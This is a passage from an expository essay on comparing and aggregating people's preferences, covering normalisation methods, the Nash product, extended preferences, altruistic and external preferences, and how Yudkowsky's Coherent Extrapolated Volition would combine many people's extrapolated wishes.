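Variance normalisation also depends on how we count the options. Suppose somebody adds a second version of B, identical except for the colour of the paperwork, which matters to neither Ana nor Ben. The copy doesn't affect range normalisation, because the best and worst scores stay the same. But under variance normalisation, A now gets about 2.42 and each version of B about 2.35, so adding the copy makes B lose to A.

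We could let the two versions share a single option's weight in the average. But most pairs of options are only partly alike, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each option.

Under this method, removing D increases B's lead over A, so whether D matters depends on which method we use. The two normalisations use only Ana's and Ben's preferences, but they also need a list of options and a decision about which features of a person's scale to equalise, and those preferences don't settle either.

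### The Nash product

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to settle bargaining problems without a common unit. For each option, we take each person's gain over the negotiation baseline, which is what each of them gets if bargaining fails, and multiply the gains:

(Ana's utility − Ana's baseline) × (Ben's utility − Ben's baseline).

If we multiply all of Ana's numbers by ten, including her baseline, every product becomes ten times as large, so the ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to all her numbers doesn't change the products, since it cancels out when we subtract the baseline.

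Ranking by the product depends on proportional changes in each person's gain. With gains measured from a baseline of 0 for both, moving from C to A makes Ana's gain four times as large but cuts Ben's to a fifth, so C beats A by 0.125 to 0.1. B scores 0 because it gives Ana no gain, however much Ben likes it.

The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Suppose a failed negotiation would also cost Ben a legal fee, making his baseline −0.1. A then scores 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 and C scores 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the winner changes from C to A. Ben's utility falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because he had more to lose if the talks failed. This may describe bargaining realistically, but it's an odd way to find out what would be best for two people, and it gives Ana a reason to make failure worse for Ben. We could choose a less threatening baseline, such as letting a randomly chosen person decide, but the result would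 still depend on which baseline we chose.

C also wins only if Ana and Ben can't gamble. If they tossed a coin between A and B, Ana could expect 0.5 and Ben 0.55, which is better for both than C. Nash assumed that the parties could use such gambles. The gamble with the highest product, about 0.278, gives A a probability of 5/9 and B a probability of 4/9.

The way the product favours gambles conflicts with expected utility theory. Peitler and Schlag prove that no group ranking that satisfies the theory's axioms can always agree with Nash's solution, and B and D show why. Each has a product of 0, because one person gains nothing, but a coin toss between them has a product of 0.25. The group would therefore strictly prefer the toss to either of its results, as with the die roll for the slice of pie. A group that maximises expected utility can't have that preference, so the product can't be its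 utility function.

In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine tested which kind of compromise people prefer. They set up group decisions in which members valued the proposals differently, worked out what the sum and the Nash product would each recommend, and asked participants to judge the recommendations. Participants strongly preferred the Nash product's recommendations. The researchers also asked large language models, whose judgements differed from the participants' in important ways.

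These results are evidence against treating addition as the obvious and neutral way to combine preferences. They are weaker evidence that the product of utilities measures anything, since people may like it only because it avoids leaving anybody with nothing. For the same reason, they might also like a rule that adds utilities but gives extra weight to whoever is worst off.

### Many common units, or none

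In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) ask more generally when a planner could consistently treat several people's utilities as having the same unit.

Their model is money in a simple economy where everyone's utility equals the number of pounds they have plus some value for everything else they own. An extra pound then always raises anyone's utility by exactly 1, so a utility difference of 5 is worth five pounds to everybody.

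Caradonna and Raines replace the pound with a "virtual commodity". This can be any rule for changing the state of society by an amount t, as long as adding zero changes nothing and adding 3 and then 4 is the same as adding 7. The commodity is a common unit for a set of utility functions if adding t raises everyone's utility by exactly t, wherever they start. It doesn't have to be something people can buy. In one of their examples, the commodity is a shift of probability from disappointing prizes to better ones.

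Every utility function has a unit of this kind on its own, but several together may not share one. Given some technical conditions, a common unit exists exactly when, at every possible state of society, some small change would raise everybody's utility at the same rate. No such change exists if two people's interests are completely opposed. For example, if Ruth and Clara could only keep or sell the cottage, they would have no common unit, because whatever helped one would harm the other.

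Caradonna and Raines prove that when a common unit exists, a planner who satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions and uses only the comparisons the unit allows must add up the utilities. This result avoids Arrow's impossibility because it allows these comparisons between people.

However, the same preferences can have many common units, which can recommend different things. For Ana and Ben, we can get a unit from any change of probabilities that benefits both of them:

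- Replacing C with an even chance of A or B gains Ana 0.25 and Ben 0.05. If we call each gain one unit, we have to multiply Ana's utilities by 4 and Ben's by 20. A then totals 6 and B totals 20.
- Replacing C with a 30 per cent chance of A and a 70 per cent chance of B gains Ana 0.05 and Ben 0.23. If we call each of those gains one unit, A totals about 20.4 and B about 4.3.

Each unit is consistent, and each relies on the assumption that one particular change is worth the same to both people. The two normalisations rely on similar assumptions. Range normalisation implies that replacing C with a 39.5 per cent chance of A and a 60.5 per cent chance of B would be worth the same to Ana and Ben. Variance normalisation implies this when the chance of A is 40.4 per cent, and that difference is enough to change the winner.

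Caradonna and Raines show that several well-known methods are related in this way. They consider people who choose between gambles over sums of money and always prefer more money to less. If the unit is a fixed shift of probability between prizes, the planner must maximise a weighted sum of expected utilities, as Harsanyi thought. The weights depend on which shift is chosen. Shifting probability from the smallest prize to the largest gives relative utilitarianism.

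The Nash product comes from a different kind of unit. Adding this unit multiplies the probability of every prize except the smallest by the same factor, and so multiplies everybody's gain over the smallest prize by that factor. The matching utilities are the logarithms of these gains. Adding the logarithms ranks options in the same way as multiplying the gains, so the Nash product is equivalent to a sum of utilities. We don't need to choose a unit for it because it already treats doubling Ana's gain as worth the same to her as doubling Ben's gain is to him. Caradonna and Raines prove that, for groups whose preferences are varied enough, these two kinds of unit and mixtures of them are the only possibilities.

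They take this to support using expected utilities or their logarithms, since critics had complained that there was no reason to prefer these to other ways of numbering the same preferences. It does rule out most of the other ways, because they have no common unit. But a choice between A and B can still depend on which of the remaining units we use.

The paper also applies the theory to taxes. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2 and different tastes for two goods, and a government can raise the same small amount of revenue by taxing either good. Economists often measure welfare by how much money a household would need, at some fixed set of prices, to be as well off as it is now. If we sum these amounts, taxing the second good is better, with a loss of about 1.31 against 1.55 for the first. But the amounts have no common unit in Caradonna and Raines's sense, while their logarithms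 do. If we sum the logarithms instead, taxing the first good is better, with a loss of about 0.65 against 0.88 for the second.

The new unit is an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes. Using it means assuming that a 1 per cent increase is worth as much to a household with an income of 2 as to a household with an income of 1. Many people would find that more plausible than assuming that an extra pound is worth the same to both, but the households' choices don't show that it's true. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that comparable utilities measure how people really feel, and they say that choosing between several possible units requires further economic or ethical considerations.

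### Would you rather be Ana with A or Ben with B?

The preferences discussed so far are only about a person's own life or the state of society. A tradition that began with Harsanyi adds preferences about *being* different people. For example, Kim might prefer being Ana, with Ana's tastes, and getting A to being Ben, with Ben's tastes, and getting B. This is called an extended preference. If Kim can rank all such combinations and gambles over them, a single utility function covers both Ana's life and Ben's. We can then compare Ana's gains with Ben's the same way we compare two of Kim's own gains.

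Greaves and Lederman argue that the question makes sense even though Kim could not have been Ben. They use an example from the philosopher John Perry, who once realised in a supermarket that somebody was spilling sugar before he realised that it was him. He straightened the bag only when he thought that *he himself* was making a mess, which is different from thinking that John Perry was. If beliefs can be about oneself in this way, preferences can be too. Kim can prefer being Ben to being Ana without preferring the impossible state of affairs in which Kim is Ben. She doesn't have to forget who she is either, since people often prefer things they know to be false.

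The harder problem is that people disagree. Harsanyi thought they ultimately wouldn't, because differences in taste have causes, which we could include in the description of each life. Greaves and Lederman borrow John Broome's reply. Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, and Neil values money more. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic work than a banker who loves banking, and Neil would rather be the banker. Each can know exactly what caused the other's tastes and still not want to have them.

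Disagreements of this kind can make judgements about well-being go round in a circle. Suppose everybody agrees that, if one has to be a banker, it is better to be Olga than Neil, and that, if one has to be an academic, it is better to be Neil than Olga. Perhaps each has a talent for the career the other prefers. Then:

1. Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
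2. Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because everyone agrees.
3. Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
4. Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because everyone agrees.

Together, the steps imply that Olga as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic. Steps 1 and 3 assume that a person's own preferences determine what is better for her, which is the theory extended preferences were supposed to rescue. Steps 2 and 4 rely only on respecting unanimous preferences.

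The most obvious way out is to require everyone's extended preferences about Olga's life to agree with Olga's own. Greaves and Lederman argue that its defender then faces three bad choices:

- If "rational" and "informed" have their ordinary meanings, the requirement is false. With the values she actually has, Olga can think so little of a banker's tastes that she would rather have them and be an academic than have them and be a banker. She then disagrees with Neil about what would be better for someone with his tastes.
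- We could say that a rational person never prefers a life that she knows to be worse. This supports the requirement, but if two rational people still disagree about two lives, neither life can be better than the other. A single person who thinks education is a curse would then stop us from saying that education makes anyone's life better.
- We could say that a rational person's preferences match the facts about well-being exactly. This removes the disagreement, but those preferences were supposed to explain the facts. Greaves and Lederman compare it to explaining that 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with correct beliefs about arithmetic.

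The first two objections seem decisive against using extended preferences to show that preferences alone determine well-being. The third version is consistent, as Greaves and Lederman admit, but it makes what a perfectly rational Olga would want depend on what everyone else would want. Someone such as an aunt could still use her own extended preferences to decide how to treat Ana and Ben, if she accepted that another aunt might compare them differently.

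To get a single comparison from several aunts, we would have to combine *their* preferences. In a companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), Greaves and Lederman show that this brings back the problem that extended preferences were supposed to solve. Matthew Adler had proposed that one life is at least as good as another only if everybody's extended preferences rank it at least as high. Under this rule, one dissenter is again enough to make two lives incomparable.

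Other rules don't do much better. Greaves and Lederman prove that if a rule respects unanimity, treats people alike and satisfies independence, then over any sufficiently varied set of lives it gives everybody a veto, meaning that if anyone prefers one life to another, the rule can't rank the second life as better. The proof also assumes that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. But it doesn't assume that every two lives are comparable, so giving up completeness won't help. Using utility functions instead of rankings doesn't help either, because the aunts' utilities lack a common unit, just as Ana's and Ben's do.

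Greaves and Lederman advise defenders of extended preferences to give up independence. That would allow a rule such as the Borda count, which uses each life's position in every person's ranking. But if we're willing to base comparisons on positions in a ranking, we could use Ana's and Ben's ordinary preferences and never ask who would rather be whom. Greaves and Lederman think it may be more promising to say that preferences have strengths we can compare between people, and that no further pattern of preferences explains this. They admit that hardly anyone has worked out this view.

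### Settling for a partial ranking

A more modest approach relies on approximate comparisons of the kind Marcus Pivato defends. These were enough to rank Nina's safety above Peter's ice cream, but not to decide about the cottage. They give a partial ranking, in which one option is above another only if it is higher on every scale we haven't ruled out.

Suppose we multiply Ben's utilities by r and leave Ana's alone. A scores 1 + 0.1r, B scores r, C scores 0.25 + 0.5r and D scores 1. If r could be anything from a tenth to ten, we can say only that A is better than D, which we knew without comparing Ana's utilities with Ben's. If we can narrow r to between 0.8 and 1.25, we can also say that A, B and D are all better than C, but we still can't rank B against A or D.

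This method allows for our uncertainty about r, and it doesn't force us to choose between range and variance normalisation, since both values of r (1 and about 1.13) lie within the narrower limits. But we still need a way to set the limits. If we try several normalisations and take the highest and lowest results, the limits depend on the list of options too. If we use what we know about Ana and Ben, such as how each of them reacts to disappointment, we are using more than their preferences over gambles. And if Ana and Ben have to choose between A and B, even the narrower limits are too wide to settle the choice, because they include values of r both above and below 10/9.

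## What happens when people's preferences are about other people's preferences?

Ana and Ben took no interest in each other, which is rare among real people. Ruth, for example, may want the cottage kept and also want Clara to be content, or to be disappointed. Before asking how to combine preferences that refer to each other, we need to know whether they determine what each person prefers.

### Two people who care about each other

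Suppose Ruth's utility has two parts. One part, x₁, is how well an option meets the wishes she has apart from Clara. The other is some fraction *a* of Clara's utility. Clara's utility has the same form:

U₁ = x₁ + aU₂

U₂ = x₂ + bU₁

Each utility depends on the other, but we can still solve the equations. Putting the second into the first gives U₁ = x₁ + ax₂ + abU₁, so

U₁ = (x₁ + ax₂) / (1 − ab) and U₂ = (x₂ + bx₁) / (1 − ab).

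If x₁ = 4, x₂ = 2 and a = b = 0.5, Ruth's utility is 5/0.75, or about 6.67, and Clara's is 4/0.75, or about 5.33. We can also find these values in rounds, starting with 4 for Ruth and 2 for Clara. In each round, Ruth's new number is 4 plus half of Clara's previous number, and Clara's is 2 plus half of Ruth's previous number. The first three rounds give 5 and 4, then 6 and 4.5, then 6.25 and 5. The changes shrink as the numbers approach the utilities above.

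The rounds don't always settle. If each sister cares twice as much about the other's utility as about her own wishes (*a* = *b* = 2), the rounds grow without limit, and the formula makes both sisters worse off whenever either gets more of what she wants. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies when utilities that depend on one another give each person a unique utility function over who gets what. For two people who wish each other well, the sensible cases have *ab* less than 1. This condition doesn't require a common scale. If we multiply Clara's utilities by ten, *a* becomes a tenth as large and *b* ten times as large, so *ab* stays the same.

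In the sensible cases, 1 − ab is a positive constant, so Ruth ranks options by x₁ + ax₂. Her preference about Clara's preferences therefore amounts to a preference about the things Clara wants. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* uses this form from the start, with each person maximising a weighted sum of everyone's personal utilities.

### "Whatever you want"

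Now suppose each sister wants only that the other be satisfied, so that x₁ = x₂ = 0 and a = b = 1. The equations reduce to U₁ = U₂. Each option could then have any utility, as long as it is the same for both sisters, so they have no basis for deciding whether to keep the cottage or sell it. Caring less about each other's satisfaction doesn't help if they still want nothing else. With a = b = 0.5, for example, the only solution gives both options a utility of 0 for both sisters.

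The problem arises even without numbers. Dziewulski and Wozny (2026) represent an altruist by a function that takes another person's preferences and returns the altruist's own, without assuming any particular way of adding utilities. If Ruth's function copies her sister Clara's ranking and Clara's copies Ruth's, any ranking is consistent as long as both have it.

A small preference about something else can be enough to give both friends' preferences content. Suppose the first friend slightly prefers noodles, with a value of 0.1, and gives the second friend's utility a weight of 0.9, while the second still wants only what the first wants (a weight of 1). Noodles then have a utility of 1 for both. The second friend's preference is entirely about the first friend's, but it now has content because the first friend's preference is partly about noodles.

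So preferences can't all be solely about other preferences. This refutes an extreme version of the view that preferences matter only relative to other preferences, but it doesn't affect the claims about strength and standpoint, since neither concerns what preferences are about. This objection also differs from the complaint that Street's constructivism is circular, which was about what justifies a set of values.

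### Counting some people's wishes more than once

Suppose Ruth cares about Clara but Clara doesn't care about Ruth, so that a = 0.5 and b = 0, and suppose we can measure their utilities on a common scale. Then U₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂ and U₂ = x₂, and the total is x₁ + 1.5x₂. The sum counts Clara's own wishes one and a half times and Ruth's only once, because Ruth's utility also includes Clara's wishes at half weight.

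If the sisters care about each other equally, neither has an advantage over the other, but both still have one over other people. With a = b = 0.5, their utilities add up to 2x₁ + 2x₂. A neighbour whom nobody cares about contributes only x₃, so his wishes count half as much as each sister's. Small amounts of concern also add up. If ten million people each give the same person's wishes a weight of one ten-millionth, those wishes count twice.

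We could remove the extra weight by adding only the x's, but this can mean overruling everybody. In an example from the *Gentle primer*, two parents consider buying their child an expensive toy. Each parent cares about the child's gain as much as about their own cost, but the parents don't care about each other, and the child is selfish.

| | One parent | Other parent | Child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
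| Personal gain or loss | −9 | −9 | +10 | **−8** |
| With concern for the child included | +1 | +1 | +10 | **+12** |

All three prefer buying the toy, so the Pareto condition requires the group to prefer it too, but their personal gains and losses add up to a net loss. To get −8 as a weighted sum of the bottom row, we would have to add the parents' utilities and *subtract* the child's. Stronger versions of Harsanyi's theorem rule out such negative weights. The *Gentle primer* points out that something everybody wants can lower the total this way only if at least two people lose personally.

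One could leave out concern for others only when people disagree. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, suggests something like this for principles of fairness in general. The Pareto condition takes priority, and principles of fairness apply when people's preferences conflict. The family would then buy the toy. Chang admits that this violates some conditions that social choice theorists often impose, but thinks them too restrictive.

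### Dworkin and the people who love Sarah

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to leave out such preferences for a different reason. He distinguished *personal* preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from *external* preferences, about what other people should get. In one of his examples, a white applicant's preference for a segregated law school might be personal, because it improves his own chances, or external, because he has contempt for black people.

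In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin argues that utilitarianism is attractive only because it treats people as equals, weighing each preference only by its intensity, no matter whose it is. Hardly anyone would accept a constitution that counted Sarah's preferences twice. Now suppose the constitution is neutral, but many people love Sarah and strongly want her preferences to count twice. If officials include this wish in their calculations, Sarah will get much more than she otherwise would. Dworkin thinks this defeats the equality that made the neutral constitution appealing.

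Similarly, in the model, if a hundred admirers each give Sarah's utility a weight of 0.01, a plain sum counts her wishes twice. If a hundred people hate somebody and each give his utility a weight of −0.01, his wishes have no effect on the total. With two hundred such people, the total rises when his wishes are frustrated.

Hare replied to examples of this kind that no actual Nazis wanted Jews gone intensely enough to outweigh the suffering involved. But as Chang points out, a large enough number of Nazis with weaker preferences could still outweigh it, as with the sadists and the patch of desert. Giving such preferences less weight wouldn't be enough either, because a larger number of Nazis could make up for the discount.

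A utilitarian could say that officials should count how disappointed Sarah's admirers would be, without endorsing their view that she matters more. Dworkin answers that this makes the utilitarian inconsistent. Utilitarianism holds that no one is in principle more entitled than anyone else to have their preferences satisfied, and a Nazi who wants Jews to get less *because they are Jews* denies this. The utilitarian can be neutral between people who like poetry and people who like a children's game, but he can't be neutral about a theory of justice that contradicts his own.

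This doesn't seem to be a real contradiction. As Chang notes, a utilitarian can believe that a political theory is false and try to talk people out of it, while still counting their disappointment for as long as they believe it. But then some people lose out because others hold views that the utilitarian thinks are mistaken, which is at least awkward. Dworkin's argument also excludes a great deal, since it applies to the political preferences of egalitarians who reject utilitarianism as much as to those of Nazis.

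Dworkin once called counting external preferences "a form of double counting". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving them out would be a kind of undercounting, because it ignores part of what some people want. If Clara's happiness matters more to Ruth than the cottage does, a calculation that includes only the cottage leaves out most of what Ruth cares about. The arithmetic fits both descriptions, so it can't determine whether 1.5 is too much weight for Clara's wishes. That depends on whether we are trying to give equal weight to people's personal interests or to everything they want.

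### Leaving out only malice

Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion. His utilitarianism counts people's special concern for family and friends among their personal preferences, but leaves out sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another for the sake of it. He still regarded the sadist as a member of the moral community whose other preferences count.

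In the model, Dworkin's rule sets *a* and *b* to 0 whether they are positive or negative, while Harsanyi's does so only when they are negative. Harsanyi's rule therefore protects people who have enemies, but it still gives Sarah twice the weight of someone with no admirers.

Either rule requires information that the utilities don't contain. Chang describes an example from Amartya Sen in which the government either taxes a richer person to help a poorer one or lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. The utilities are the same in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires knowing where the gains come from.

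Whether to count one person's wish that another be worse off depends on the reason for it. Ruth might want Clara to lose because she enjoys seeing it, or because she thinks Clara cheated their brother. Harsanyi's rule should presumably leave out the first wish, but we need a moral view of our own to say whether the second is malice or a sense of justice.

Dworkin's distinction has a similar problem, as he partly admits. People who object to pornographic posters may dislike the sight, feel ashamed of their own interest, or resent what their neighbours are getting away with. He thinks these motives are so mixed together that we can't separate them even in the vocabulary we use to describe them. Chang adds that Dworkin needs a narrow definition of a "good", because otherwise a bigot could describe his wish to exclude a group as a wish for his own enjoyment of a town without them.

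### Can people's own preferences supply the filter?

The political theorist Robert Goodin called such exclusions "input filters", and his book *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* has a chapter on "laundering preferences". Someone who wants to launder preferences while still basing everything on what people want could appeal to preferences about preferences. Suppose Ruth resents Clara but is ashamed of it, and would gladly take a pill to make the resentment go away. If we ignore Ruth's wish to see Clara disappointed, we are following another of her own wishes rather than an outside standard.

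This seems right for Ruth, but it doesn't help with people who approve of their own hatred. Dworkin's Nazi may be proud of his preference and want to feel it more strongly. The method can also remove too much. Suppose a woman grew up believing she should never want anything for herself. She may disown her wish for a day's rest, though a decent aggregate should include such wishes.

We could instead let everybody vote on whose preferences should count. Most people would probably vote to leave out the Nazis'. But in a different town, most people might vote to leave out an unpopular minority's wishes, and their votes would themselves be external preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to avoid paternalism when someone else decides which of a person's preferences matter.

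Higher-order preferences can therefore filter out preferences that conflict with a person's own ideals, but they don't help when the ideals themselves are the problem. If the claim about standpoint is right, this isn't surprising. The aunt can refuse to count malice because *she* opposes it, but she can't then claim to be only adding up what other people want.

### Preferences about how to aggregate

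People also have preferences about how preferences should be combined. Someone who wants gains to the worst off to count for more is giving an opinion about how to work out the total. Treating her like Sarah's admirers, as having one more wish to include in that total, seems to misunderstand her. Chang cites the political philosopher Brian Barry, who thought it would be rather eccentric for a utilitarian to count Barry's judgement about social welfare as part of the utilitarian's own calculation of it.

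Adler treats moral preferences as verdicts of this kind. He thinks a person's preferences should count towards her well-being only if they are self-interested, and her moral preferences should count only if they are impartial. Requiring impartiality excludes the Nazi's preferences and probably those of Sarah's admirers, but impartial people can still disagree. Adler sees nothing incoherent in a woman setting aside her own position in society and still favouring much higher taxes because equality fits the values that she and her parents have always held.

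Suppose three impartial judges each rank the four options that Ana and Ben faced, using one of the methods from that example.

| Judge's method | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Sum after range normalisation | A, then B and D tied, then C |
| Sum after variance normalisation | B, A, D, C |
| Nash product | C, A, then B and D tied |

Adler proves a theorem about combining such rankings. Its conditions are unanimity, equal treatment and independence, much the same as in Greaves and Lederman's result about vetoes. If there are at least three options, the judges might have any rankings, and some options may remain unranked, then only one rule meets these conditions. Under that rule, one option is at least as good as another exactly when *every* judge ranks it at least as high. For our judges, A and B are each better than D, and no other pair is comparable. The rule therefore doesn't rank A, B and C against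 one another, and these are the three options the judges disagree about most.

A majority vote among the judges would choose A, which beats B and C by two votes to one and D by three to none. Majority voting can satisfy Adler's conditions if the judges' possible rankings are limited enough. But Adler also thinks that the same pattern of rankings should give the same result whatever the options are. This requirement brings back the unanimity rule for every choice among three or more options if, for each number of options, there is at least one set of that size that the judges might rank in any way.

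Adler doubts that the judges' moral views have strengths we could compare. It makes sense to say that curing Ron's headaches would improve his life more than a bigger television would, but it would be strange to say that a law on factory farming leaves a believer in animal rights more *morally satisfied* than a sceptic. Adler may be too quick to conclude that moral preferences don't come in degrees, since people do say that one injustice is much worse than another. But they are comparing injustices within their own moral view, and comparing degrees between judges would require another common scale.

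Adler also considers giving up independence, on the ground that the unanimity rule leaves too many options unranked. The judges could then use the Borda count, which in this case also picks A. But they may disagree about whether to use it, and then they need a way to settle that disagreement too. They can stop when they reach a method that all of them accept. If all three are willing to be outvoted, their own preferences settle the matter in favour of A. If the judge who favours C refuses, the other two can still outvote her, but they can't justify it by a rule that everyone accepted.

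## How would coherent extrapolated volition combine many people's wishes?

Judges who can't agree on how to combine people's wishes might hope that they would agree if they knew more and had longer to think. CEV extends this hope to everyone alive, since the AI would also extrapolate people's wishes about how to combine wishes. Some steps in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* deal with one person at a time, but others require comparing people.

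### Extrapolating one person

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is in there. It is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known. The AI would model Fred's mind and predict what he would want after four kinds of change:

- If he *knew more*, he would ask for the right box.
- If he *thought faster*, which also covers thinking better, he might drop an elaborate plan for reaching a banana and see that three ropes and a teddy bear would do.
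- If he *were more the person he wished he were*, he would give up some desires. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.
- If he *had grown up farther together* with everyone else, other people would have influenced him. The AI has to predict this too, since nobody forms values alone in a padded cell.

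None of this requires a common scale. Even the last change requires only a prediction of who would persuade whom, though it may give persuasive people more influence over the result.

Fred's own wishes also determine which of his desires count, so Yudkowsky mostly uses a person's present attitudes to choose the method of idealisation. He tries to avoid circularity by idealising Fred in rounds. We can't ask what a wiser Fred would mean by "wisdom" until we know what wisdom is, but we can ask what a better-informed Fred would mean by it. We can then make Fred wiser in that sense and ask him again. The answers may eventually stop changing, though the result could depend on which change to Fred comes first.

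### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names three ways in which an extrapolation can be a poor guide, and says he will probably replace them with something more elegant:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. Fred might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, with no way to narrow it down.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If Fred gets a banana he won't want it, and if he doesn't get one he'll complain.
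- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible. Sparing Steve is at a medium distance.

If there is too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

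### Coherence and influence

Coherent extrapolated volition compares people when it measures *coherence*. Coherence is strong agreement, without strong disagreement, among many extrapolated volitions that are clear and predictable on the point at issue. It rises as more people agree and as they support their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, but muddled opposition lowers it less than clear opposition does.

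*Influence* is what the AI does on the basis of coherence. Yudkowsky wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

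This caution seems sensible, but the line between preventing and steering isn't always clear. If the only options are to sell the cottage or keep it, preventing a sale means keeping it. Yudkowsky tries to address this by asking how narrow a slice of the possible futures the AI would rule out or aim for. But measuring those slices raises the same difficulty as counting options in variance normalisation.

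Yudkowsky also says that coherence is not a simple majority vote. In his example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60 per cent. Ignoring muddle, if there are a hundred people and each of the sixty has a preference of size 1, the ten outweigh them only if each of the ten has a preference larger than 6. According to the claim about strength, no such number exists.

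Yudkowsky doesn't define a scale for this comparison. He mentions emotion and settled philosophy as signs of strength, but one person may feel more strongly while another has the more settled philosophy. A lifelong pacifist, for example, may be calm while a man who wants a war is furious about an insult he heard that morning. We can check whether one person is muddled by looking for contradictions in her own views, without comparing her with anyone else, but we still have to decide how many muddled people it takes to balance one clear-headed opponent.

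*CEV-inspired models*, a LessWrong post, supplies the missing procedure. The AI predicts what each person would choose in hypothetical situations and uses the person's stated views to repair inconsistencies. It then applies range normalisation and adds up the results. When a commenter asked whether CEV could avoid comparing utilities by treating everyone's input equally, the author replied that he normalises the utilities before adding them.

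Another commenter described an effect like the one demolition has on Ruth's scale. Alice and Bob both like cookies, but Bob would also hate to be whipped, so a cookie takes up less of his scale. Alice therefore gets more cookies, even though nobody was ever going to whip Bob. If a cookie takes up all of Alice's scale and a hundredth of Bob's, her wish for one counts a hundred times as much as his.

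### How far can agreement go by itself?

Perhaps CEV can do without a scale by acting only where people agree. Yudkowsky insists that the procedure doesn't force volitions to cohere, and he accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything in the relevant sense. But he expects reflection to increase agreement, because many disputes depend on factual errors or bad reasoning. He also thinks that hatreds tend to cancel out, since enemies hate each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This seems too hopeful, because if most people dislike the same small group, their hostile wishes add up too.

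Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone would still want, on reflection, not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. So the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings alone. If it found no agreement even about paperclips, its designers would most likely have chosen a silly way to extrapolate people's wishes, and they should rethink it. They couldn't do this many times, though, because after a dozen attempts the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose flaws were hidden.

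Strict agreement is just the Pareto condition and needs no common scale. It rules out demolishing the cottage, because both sisters would rather let or sell it than demolish it, but it doesn't settle whether to keep, let or sell it.

Doing nothing works well for pizza because each person can choose a topping. But there is only one cottage. If the AI does nothing and the sisters never agree, nobody sells it, which suits Ruth. So if the AI acts only when people agree, it favours whoever likes what happens when it does nothing.

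Arbital also suggests that if two people can have only one kind of juice, we should look for one they both like, and otherwise flip a coin or do something similar. A coin toss doesn't need a common scale either, but the sisters would disagree about whether to use one, because Ruth would rather rent out the cottage than take an even chance of keeping or selling it, and Clara would rather take the chance.

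Strict agreement is also very hard to get from billions of people. Suppose each of eight billion people has only a one-in-a-billion chance of dissenting, independently of the others. The chance that nobody dissents is then about e⁻⁸, or one in 3,000. Some people want humanity to die out, so even the rule against paperclips might fail. CEV therefore has to require agreement from nearly everyone instead of everyone.

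We can count dissenters without measuring how strongly they feel, and Yudkowsky imagines the AI estimating with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something. But large majorities can still prefer each option to the next and the last to the first, as majorities of the three heirs did over the field. In such a circle of *m* options, a person with consistent preferences can agree with the majority on at most *m* − 1 of the *m* comparisons, so at least one majority can include no more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the people. Requiring majorities of more than 95 per cent therefore rules out circles of up to 20 options, but not longer ones. Actual preferences may never form such a circle, though a superintelligence choosing between possible futures would have far more than 20 options.

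A more serious problem is that counting how many people favour something ignores how much each person has at stake. If ninety-nine people get ice cream and Nina gets stabbed, 99 per cent may be in favour. As Yudkowsky suggests, we could make it easier for a few people to block something than to bring it about. That would protect Nina, but it would also let anyone with a trivial objection block almost anything, unless we can tell trivial objections from serious ones. So without a scale for comparing what people have at stake, we can use agreement to rule out some disasters that hardly anybody wants, but we can't reproduce the example in which 10 per cent outweigh 60.

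### Letting people rewrite the procedure

While writing, Yudkowsky came to regard CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure meant mainly to find out what procedure people want instead. He then considered the rules about coherence and influence optional, because a starting procedure that requires compromise may be almost impossible to replace, since people would have to compromise even on whether to drop that requirement.

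For a similar reason, he rejects starting with a separate volition for each individual. A collective procedure could decide to give everyone their own domain, but separate individuals would have no way to decide collectively how their domains should interact.

Letting people rewrite the rules is a good precaution against the designers' mistakes, but the first round still needs a rule. Suppose that on reflection 60 per cent of people want majority rule and 40 per cent want to require unanimity. Whichever rule we start with will stay, because the majority would vote to keep majority rule, while the 40 per cent would block any change from unanimity. A commenter on *CEV-inspired models* proposed using each version of CEV to design the next, and noted that the series might converge, oscillate, run out of control or reach an end point that depends on the first version.

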